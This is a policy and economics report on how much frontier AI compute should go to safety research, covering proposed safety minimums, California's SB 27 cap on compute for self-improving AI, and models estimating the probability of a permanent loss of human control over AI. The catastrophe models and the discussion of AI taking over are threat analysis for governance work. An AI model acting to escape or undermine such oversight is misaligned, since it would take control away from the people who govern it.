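The better argument for disclosure is that it lets others check a commitment. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for pacing needs verified allocation data, including those that never mention compute, because a company could otherwise evade the restriction by using unmonitored chips. The same argument applies when a company promises a share of its own compute to safety research, but not to chip levies or grants to outsiders, which are easy to check without such data. Lifland regards publication as desirable but not strictly necessary, since a regulator could enforce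 a rule using confidential figures. Publication matters more for a voluntary pledge, because public pressure may be the only way to enforce it.

Even a verified limit on capability research would not by itself move much compute to safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, which frees 46 percentage points. Of these, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to non-capability R&D and 7 to safeguard classifiers. A required minimum share for safety research would target that research directly, and it should be easier to audit than a cap. The auditor would need to know the company's total compute but would have to classify only the jobs that the company claims as safety research.

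## Legal minimums for safety compute and California's SB 27

The idea of a fixed share for safety is older than these auditing plans. In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

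Safety's share of a company's research budget can differ from its share of research compute, because budgets also pay salaries. Suppose safety gets a third of the budget, and safety teams spend half their money on compute while capability teams spend 80 percent. Safety would then get about 24 percent of research compute, which is still four times the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for one week of July 2026.

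### Minimum shares and compulsory publication

The call had no legal force. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a legal requirement that would apply directly to compute. The US government would require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. This would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, so at least five-sixths of research compute would go to safety.

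The 70 percent lets companies keep earning money while they do less research. Companies could abuse it by training on their customers' data, or by having another firm generate training data with their models and send it back. They would therefore have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

The AI Futures Project would apply these numbers once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expected between 2027 and 2030. It recommends piloting a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent straight away.

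A safety minimum normally requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would do this badly, because companies know far more about their own projects and most research mixes safety with capability. Its solution, inspired by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is to make companies publish all results and code from the safety compute by default. By prior agreement, companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask an outside auditor for further redactions. The auditor would see the full records and make sure that any capability advance was published.

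Publication is meant to remove the reason to cheat, because a company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Anyone could also spot a flagrant violation by reading the published results.

The incentive is weakened because the company has to spend the compute on published work either way. Suppose a capability experiment costs $3 million in chip time and would earn the company $10 million if kept secret, but only $2 million once rivals can copy it. Without a minimum, the company would not run the experiment publicly. With one, it has to spend the $3 million anyway, and $2 million may be more than it would earn from a safety experiment. The AI Futures Project allows for some leakage by modelling the 25 percent for safety as advancing capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research would.

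Publication could also make the safety research worse. A company might keep its best models and production code out of the experiments to avoid leaking them, so researchers would study systems unlike the ones that matter. Foreign competitors could also read the results. The AI Futures Project accepts that leaking secrets makes more sense under an international agreement than under a US-only rule.

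Because of these problems, it suggests starting at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until they worked, then raise the minimum. A company could also meet its obligation by donating compute to safety nonprofits. As an alternative to publication, auditors could judge whether the work was really safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights in it.

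The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could already require companies to slow down and would need almost no preparation to do so. A commenter on its blog objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, so an agency would have no clear power to regulate it, and that a new statute would take too long.

### A cap on capability research

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed limiting capability research and leaving companies to decide what to do with the rest of their compute. Their invented company changes as follows:

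| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Non-capability R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together count as capability work, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen's main estimate assumes a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027. They estimate that this would delay by roughly a year the intelligence explosion, by which they mean a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems improving AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

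A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If a company's total compute quadruples every year and it cuts capability work from 66 to 15 percent of that total, its capability compute returns to the original amount after about 13 months, when the total has grown 4.4-fold. This ignores improvements in algorithms, but it shows why a percentage cap delays growth in capability compute without stopping it. The company can also increase its research allowance by expanding its customer business. Under a 15 percent cap, every 85 chips it adds for customers allow it to add 15 for capability research.

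The AI Futures Project had pointed out another weakness in August. A constant percentage gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, although extra time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. But a percentage applies equally to every company, whereas a government could more easily use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes.

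### Why a cap does not guarantee safety research

Unlike a cap on capability compute, a safety minimum guarantees some compute for safety. If x is again the capability share and s the safety share, a cap of 15 percent requires x ≤ 0.15 but allows s = 0, because the company can give all the compute it frees to customers. A minimum of 5 percent requires s ≥ 0.05, but x can still be as high as 0.95.

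In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capability R&D rises from 4 to 11 percent of total compute because they chose to give it some of the freed compute. If the company had given all the freed compute to customers, this research would have stayed at 4 percent of the total, but its share of R&D compute would still have risen from about 6 to 17 percent because capability research had shrunk. Anyone judging whether a cap has helped safety research should therefore look at GPU-hours as well as the share.

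A low minimum, by contrast, would hardly slow capability research. If all the non-capability R&D in the example is safety research, a 5 percent minimum would move just one percentage point of compute, though that could be worth a lot of money at a large company. A law that aims both to slow AI down and to pay for safety research therefore needs both a cap and a minimum.

### What SB 27 would require

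California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, would cap computing power for self-improving AI and could lead to a minimum for safety compute. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

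The most detailed analysis comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, published by the AI Futures Project. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, though they also list many faults. By their account, the main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", a company that meets two tests:

- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
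- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D over the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay.

Becker said the bill would cover the five labs moving fastest, without naming them.

| Measure | Start date | Still undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on the share of compute for frontier AI R&D | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | 1 April 2027 | The length |
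| State power to set a minimum for safety compute | July 2027 | Whether the state will use it, and at what level |
| Independent verification of compute reports | 1 October 2028 | Who pays, and how much |

The cap covers training, experiments and the AI agents that help with research. Companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and their use of compute, including surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the reports would divide compute use into risk mitigation, R&D and serving customers. The publication prepares its summaries with AI assistance, so these categories may not match the bill's exact wording.

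The wait starts when a company last changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Until it ends, the company may train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to how it designs or trains frontier models. With a six-month wait, for example, a model finished in May could not help develop its successor until November. If the company retrained the model in August, a new six-month wait would begin.

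Lifland and colleagues like the combination because a cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect once AI does most of the research. The wait could also help safety researchers, who could use the newest model at once while their colleagues in capability research had to use an older one. But this would give those colleagues a reason to describe their work as safety research.

The California Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the wait every quarter. From July 2027 it could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. The safety minimum is therefore much less certain than the cap, and SB 27 could take full effect without ever requiring compute for safety research.

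Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and civil fines. The maximum fine for each violation would be the greater of $1 million a day or a percentage of global annual revenue that the bill leaves blank. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, or about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. For a company that size, the fine would be small compared with the value of an extra year of unrestricted research, so the missing percentage matters a great deal.

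### The bill's prospects and its first critics

California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass. For SB 27 to take effect in April 2027, it would have to pass as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January, which would leave the legislature less than three months.

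Congress could also block the law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws specifically regulating AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it when the California bills appeared.

The first reactions were mostly favourable. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentator's reading of the bill, quotes individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support it. Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, but would not have done so a year earlier because he feared the state would apply such a law badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because AI may soon be able to improve itself. He still expects some "very good objections" to the bill's main provisions.

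Roon, who posts about AI under a pseudonym, was more doubtful. Mowshowitz reports that he has mixed feelings about the bill and dislikes its fractional compute caps, though he supports other provisions. Before Becker introduced SB 27, the think tank IFP proposed making any slowdown conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, and would encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only after they crossed a threshold. SB 27's cap would start on a fixed date whether or not anyone had found such a risk.

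### Relabelled work

A company can comply with a cap or a minimum on paper by changing how it classifies its projects. If it labels capability research as safety research, it reduces the share that counts towards the cap and raises the share that counts towards the minimum.

SB 27 would also let companies manipulate their figures without mislabelling anything. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, which Lifland and colleagues criticise as unfair and easy to game. Suppose a company has two clusters with the same theoretical speed, and the customer-serving cluster runs at 40 percent of that speed while the research cluster runs at 20 percent. Research takes half of the company's compute if measured by theoretical speed, but only a third if measured by operations actually performed. A company with many kinds of chips would have more such choices, so the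 state should prescribe one method for everyone.

Companies could also move research to outside firms. A startup could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the startup's compute would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would then get the results.

Compulsory publication would help with some of this. The AI Futures Project suggests one way to combine it with a waiting period, in which companies would do all their safety research on the compute reserved for published work. Applied to SB 27, this would let safety researchers use the newest model immediately, but only for work they publish. A company could no longer use the safety exemption for secret capability research, though it could still gain something from capability research it published.

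### Whether safety teams could absorb the compute

A large minimum might give safety researchers more chips than they can use well. At a company with a million H100-equivalents and 500 safety researchers, a 25 percent minimum would give each researcher 500 chips running all year, which would cost about $8.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A 5 percent minimum would give each researcher 100 chips, which would cost about $1.75 million.

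This becomes harder as the company grows. If its compute quadruples every year and the safety team stays the same size, the 100 chips per person become 1,600 after two years. To keep the number constant, the company would have to quadruple its safety staff every year, and experienced researchers are hard to find. If the required compute grows faster than the team, the company might run large experiments of little value or leave the chips idle. Idle chips would matter little to someone who mainly wants to slow AI down, but they would contribute nothing to safety research.

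There are several ways to use more compute without hiring at that speed. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs a lot of compute, as does monitoring AI systems while they run. Spare compute could be donated to nonprofits, though they may also be short of staff. AI agents could do more of the research if people could check the results. Because agents might take on this work, today's headcount is a poor guide to how much compute safety teams could use in 2028.

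If monitoring tools such as safeguard classifiers counted toward a 5 percent minimum, the company in Dean and Larsen's example would meet it without doing anything new. The term "risk mitigation", as Data Governance Signal uses it, could easily cover these classifiers. A minimum intended to support research should exclude routine monitoring or have a separate figure for it.

The absorption problem is a good argument against requiring 25 percent at once, but a weak one against requiring 5 percent. A regulator could raise the minimum as teams grew, or temporarily set it in GPU-hours per researcher.

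### The exemption below 10^25 FLOP

Lifland and colleagues consider the exemption for smaller models one of the bill's two main faults. The cap and the wait apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with models just below that threshold.

This loophole matters because better algorithms let small models catch up with older, larger ones. If the compute needed for a given ability fell fivefold a year, for example, a new model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would match a year-old one trained with 4.5 × 10^25. The company would then have little reason to wait for permission to use its large model. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for a new small model to beat an older, larger one that the company could use only after waiting several months.

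The exemption could also reduce the number of companies covered, because only R&D on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion test. A company that moved enough of its research to smaller models could fall below $1 billion and avoid the cap altogether.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it should not burden small startups, because the $1 billion test would still protect them if it counted R&D on models of every size. The state could also keep the 10^25 FLOP test to decide which companies to cover, then apply the cap and the wait to all their AI research.

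### Late verification

The cap would start 18 months before independent verification of the figures becomes mandatory in October 2028. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. Their other main worry is that the bill may do too little, too late. They expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, well before verification begins.

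Companies would still take a legal risk by publishing false reports during those 18 months. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties were harsh. Employees did expose the shortage of compute on OpenAI's superalignment team, but only after the team had failed. The fines in SB 27 may also not be harsh enough for whistleblowing to work as verification.

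A companion bill, AB 1, might help. Mowshowitz says it would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53, California's existing transparency law. If both bills passed, the legislature could let those evaluators inspect compute records from the day the cap takes effect. Bringing the verification date forward and giving the Office of Emergency Services its own power to audit would be better still.

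### Lost competitiveness

SB 27 would bind a few companies but not their foreign rivals. IFP warns that slowing AI could also delay economic growth, scientific discoveries and new medicines, which would be harmful even without foreign competition. How to divide the cost of compliance between companies is a separate problem.

The AI Futures Project's reply focuses on China. The project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need around a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely. Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones and use algorithms discovered in the United States, so a slowdown in the US would slow them as well. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign governments, so a stronger American model might soon be stolen. If China came close to taking the lead, the US could speed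 up again.

How much a delay would shrink the US lead over China depends heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If most of it does, a year's delay might shorten the lead by only a few months. If Chinese companies could continue at their present speed without American models to copy, a year's delay would eliminate the lead. The AI Futures Project's numbers are its own estimates, and basing a long-lasting cap on them would be risky.

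Companies might not lose money in the short term. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, which could bring in much more revenue if there is enough demand. The loss would come later, when the company's new model was weaker than an unrestricted competitor's. A small safety minimum would do far less of this damage. In the same example, a 5 percent minimum would move one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety, which would set the company's capability research back by about four days at fourfold annual growth.

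## A model of who should give up compute for safety

In that last example, the extra safety compute came out of capability research, but it could also come from customers, who would then get less service. Gan's economic model compares the two sources by how much risk each removes for a given loss of customer services. In the model, a regulator sets the compute shares of a single frontier developer and tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

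The model covers a short period in which AI speeds up AI research. The period starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project, and a companion paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), explains them in more detail.

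### How compute turns into progress

As before, the company's three compute shares satisfy x + s + i = 1. Capability advances at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x, s, i | Shares for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% |
| t | Months since the Automated Coder | 18 months to the end at full speed |
| F | Capability, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end | Starts at 0 |
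| dF/dt | Capability gained per month | Follows from the equation |
| K | The company's total compute, relative to the start | Doubles every six months |
| φ(F) | Productivity of research that uses models of capability F | Rises tenfold |
| ε | Elasticity, or how strongly the pace responds to research compute | 0.5 |

Full speed means the company's usual allocation with no regulation. With an elasticity of one half, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. If the company halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the pace falls to (0.25/0.50)^0.5, or about 71 percent, of what it would be at a 50 percent share with the same models and total compute.

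At 71 percent of the pace, the 18 months of work would take 25.5 months if compute stayed constant. But compute keeps doubling, so the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. It finishes after 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months.

### How safety research lowers the risk

Two kinds of danger enter the model. Having a powerful model is dangerous for as long as the company has it, and training a stronger one adds danger with every step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. The danger at any moment, called the hazard rate, is

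λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger per month of having a model of capability F, k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 halves all later danger. The total hazard H is the hazard rate summed over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H).

Safety knowledge grows each month by σ × y(s), where σ is 0.086, s is the share of compute spent on safety, and y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s/0.05). The first term represents what a company learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The second term depends on compute and has diminishing returns, so tripling the safety share from 5 to 15 percent makes the company learn only about 37 percent faster.

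The regulator must respect two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay stands in for a rival that might otherwise catch up. Gan values services at the square root of customer compute times model quality, so each further unit of compute taken from customers reduces the value of their services by more than the last. Cutting their share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent reduces that value by 1 − √(35.2/45), or about 11.5 percent, and raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. Gan chose the 11.5 percent limit as a policy setting. How much society should spend on safety is a separate problem, which the economist Charles Jones has tried to solve.

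### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Moving compute from customers to safety reduces their services immediately but leaves the development schedule unchanged, while moving it from capability research delays all later development. Each percentage point moved from research postpones the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. On balance, a point from research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point from customers.

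The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when the company no longer needs compute for capability research and can offer it to them. How much they lose by waiting depends on how much of this compute they could use. Once the period ends, they could use anywhere from 45 percent of the company's compute, as before, to 95 percent, which is everything except the safety share.

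| Source of one percentage point for safety | Hazard removed | Cost in services | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The cost is in units of a service index that totals 31.3 for the 18 months at full speed.

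Taking a point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking one from customers, so research is the better source as long as the resulting loss is no more than 25 percent larger, or about 0.49 units. The loss reaches that limit when customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after the period ends. If they would get more than that, delay hurts them so much that it is better to take some of their compute now. Research remains the better source below that share because customers have less to gain from an early finish.

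This threshold is sensitive to the starting assumptions. If the company begins with more than 64 percent of its compute in capability research, or if the elasticity is below 0.31, the compute should come from research even if customers could later use everything. If the research share is below 42 percent or the elasticity is above 0.85, it should come from customers even if they could never use more than they do now. A larger service budget favours taking compute from research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. Once the budget exceeds about 30 percent, the next unit of compute should come from research even if customers could later use 95 percent.

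Gan also compares the model with the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year, and the rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that a company in this position should take extra safety compute from capability research, since its customers are already short of capacity. The figures don't prove this, because the research share could be below 64 percent once free users and internal use are excluded.

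Estimates of demand for AI services support the same conclusion, because they suggest that the value of extra compute to customers falls quickly, so a large supply at the end of the period would be worth little more to them than a moderate one. In the baseline with 95 percent redeployment, customers should give up the compute, but the evidence from 2026 favours taking it from capability research, at least at a company like Anthropic.

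Where the compute for safety comes from also matters more at such a company. Suppose customers could not use any of the freed compute. In the baseline, letting the regulator cut both research and customer services, rather than customer services alone, lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. If the company starts with 65 percent of its compute in research, the reduction is 8.5 points.

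### Why safety spending should come early

Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a company at full speed crosses in the last three months. Customers also lose fewer services when the company moves compute to safety early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then, so each percentage point of its compute provides less. Discounting future services at 3 percent a year favours waiting, but this effect is small when compute doubles every six months.

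Giving safety a constant 14.8 percent of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. The regulator could instead give safety 25.8 percent until capability reaches 0.3 and then return its share to 5 percent, which lowers the probability to 52.1 percent for the same loss of services and with no delay to capability. With twelve stages instead of two, the best schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers the probability to 51 percent.

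The early part of development takes up most of the time because progress accelerates. At full speed, the company takes about 12 months to reach a capability of 0.3 and 15 months to reach 0.5, where the twelve-stage schedule brings safety's share of compute back down to 5 percent.

The schedule conflicts with the advice to start a legal minimum at about 5 percent and raise it as the rules improve and safety teams grow. In Gan's model, a company can move a third of its compute to safety overnight, without first hiring anyone or developing methods. A real company would need time for both. But the model starts only when AI can automate software engineering, so a minimum could rise in the years before then and peak when the Automated Coder arrives. A regulator that waited for the Automated Coder before raising the minimum would miss the months in which safety compute does the most good.

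### The figures of 51 and 14 percent

The main result is that customer-funded safety research, concentrated early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on the starting probability used as an input. The AI Futures Project chose 75 percent for a worked example, and 25 percent is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

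In both results, the policy removes just under half of the total hazard. Lowering the probability from 75 to 51 percent corresponds to reducing the hazard from 1.39 to 0.71, and lowering it from 25 to 14 percent corresponds to reducing the hazard from 0.29 to 0.15. The same proportional cut would lower a starting probability of 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

Even the fraction removed depends on how well safety research is assumed to work. In the AI Futures Project's example, the probability falls from 75 to 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and sets σ to match. Under that assumption, the best twelve-stage schedule lowers the probability to 51 percent. If the pause lowered it only to 50 percent, the schedule would lower it to 58, and if the pause lowered it to 30 percent, the schedule would lower it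 to 43. Because the model assumes that safety research works this well, it provides no evidence that it does. Its comparison of funding sources depends less on this assumption, since the threshold stays between 62 and 65 percent in all these cases.

### Committing to a share before knowing what works

A law or a pledge may have to fix the safety share before anyone knows how productive the research will be. Gan models this with 13 versions of how safety research might work. The regulator must choose one set of constant shares that respects both limits in every version. It picks the set with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best constant shares if the right version were known. If customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end, the regulator gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent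 to safety and 35.5 percent to customers.

| How safety research works | Catastrophe at full speed | With the fixed shares | Regret in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Learning also grows with the amount of compute | 59.2% | 35.2% | 0 |
| Safety research also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Both of the previous two changes | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

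In the ten versions where safety research does not advance capability, the regret at this budget is at most 0.15 points, whatever customers can use later. The regulator's best choice is to buy nearly all the safety compute its budget allows, whether the research works well or badly. Even then, a catastrophe remains almost certain if safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline.

In the versions of the model with spillovers, a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute does. Extra safety research then brings better models sooner and takes less away from customers, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could set a larger safety share. A regulator who doesn't know has to allow for the possibility that there may be no spillover. That regulator mostly just misses the benefit of a larger share, since the fixed shares perform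 almost as well with the spillover as without it.

Finding out in advance whether safety research advances capability would reduce the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, but finding out whether the research is unproductive would not reduce it. This strengthens the case for making companies report mixed research separately, though they may need new accounts to do so. Anthropic, for example, says in its registration statement that it manages compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

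### Several companies instead of one

A model with a single company that follows a regulator's orders leaves out competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. The government can fix the share of compute that goes to safety, and each company divides the rest between capability research and serving customers.

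If the government raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the companies raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Interpolating from Gan's other results suggests that it would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent, so the extra capability research cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

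That is probably too pessimistic. The model leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs, and the companies put 75 percent of their compute into capability research, 25 percent into safety, and none into serving customers. Real companies need income from customers, which limits how much compute they can move into the race.

A common limit on capability research can lower the risk much further. With safety still at 25 percent, the limit that is best for the three companies jointly reduces the probability of catastrophe to 4 percent. But such limits are extreme. With safety at 5 percent, the joint optimum puts less than 0.1 percent of compute into capability research and extends the timeline from 18 months to 69. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common limit is 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent. A company that adopts the extreme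 limit alone achieves about 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. These results support combining a safety minimum with a cap on capability research, as long as both apply to every company.

Voluntary audits do not change the companies' incentives to race. In September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and five large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety controls and outside audits. The accord does not set a share of compute for safety or limit capability research. Gan thinks it could make development safer but would not slow the race.

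In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that competition works against safety. The firms in their model divide resources between speed and safety, with no separate share for customers, so putting more into safety leaves less for speed. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Firms may even keep racing when they expect the result to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, they keep racing because a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out.

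The two approaches differ on how much one company can achieve by promising to slow down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible promise leads competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's baseline, competitors do not react to a small cut, and even if one company nearly stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. Their reaction depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize they would respond to a small cut by speeding up. The effect of a voluntary pledge therefore depends on how rivals see the market, which the company making the pledge can't be sure of.

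Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that taking compute away could increase the risk of a catastrophe when there are few firms, because each may use additional resources partly for safety. Above a critical number of firms, however, additional resources make a catastrophe more likely.

### Learning that depends on the share, and a danger that ends

In the one-company model, a safety share of 5 percent produces the same amount of knowledge every month, even though the company's compute grows eightfold over the 18 months. This could be roughly right if experiments on larger models need proportionally more compute. It is too pessimistic if researchers can use the extra chips to run more experiments.

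Gan tests an alternative assumption, that the part of learning that needs compute also grows with the square root of the company's total compute. Under this assumption, the risk at full speed falls from 75 to 59 percent. The case for spending early is also weaker, because later chips are more useful for safety as well as for customers, though early knowledge would still protect against more of the danger ahead.

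The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once top-expert-dominating AI exists, perhaps because an AI that is still under control could help align its successors. If a quarter of the danger of having such a model persisted and declined only as safety knowledge grew, the probability of catastrophe would be 96 percent at full speed and 85 percent with the fixed shares. If all of that danger persisted at first, the probabilities would be 99.98 and 99.25 percent. The threshold for choosing between customers and capability research would rise only from 63.5 to 65.8 percent, but compute from either source would then add little safety.

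## Reporting thresholds and the fees that could be attached to them

The regulator in Gan's model already knows which company it is dealing with and how much compute that company has. Real governments have to find this out, and several do so by setting a reporting threshold. A developer that trains a model with more than a stated amount of compute must give the government certain information and follow certain safety procedures. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws. These laws raise almost no money, but lawmakers could add a fee, earmark the fines or require developers to fund research.

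### Counting the operations in a training run

Engineers usually estimate the compute for pretraining with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The same model would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

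Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 10 trillion tokens, well below either threshold.

Reinforcement learning adds to the total compute because the model has to generate answers and then train on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. Generating and training on 5 trillion tokens would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP to the 200-billion-parameter model's total, bringing it to 2 × 10^25. New York's law explicitly counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after pretraining ends.

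At the chip speed and the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of about $40 billion a year, so a single run at the higher threshold would be about a third of 1 percent of its annual spending on them. A threshold on individual training runs can identify a frontier developer, but it gives little indication of the developer's total compute use.

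### What developers owe above the line

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for the stricter duties | Applies from | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in the previous year | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
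| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in the previous year | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU law has the lowest threshold and the heaviest duties. Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, manage severe risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta has not signed and must show that it complies in another way. Under the code, developers should have outside evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already found safe. Evaluators should get enough compute and staff, and the code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access.

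In California, a developer above both thresholds must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. Normally every quarter, the developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

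*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports match California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and renew it at least every two years.

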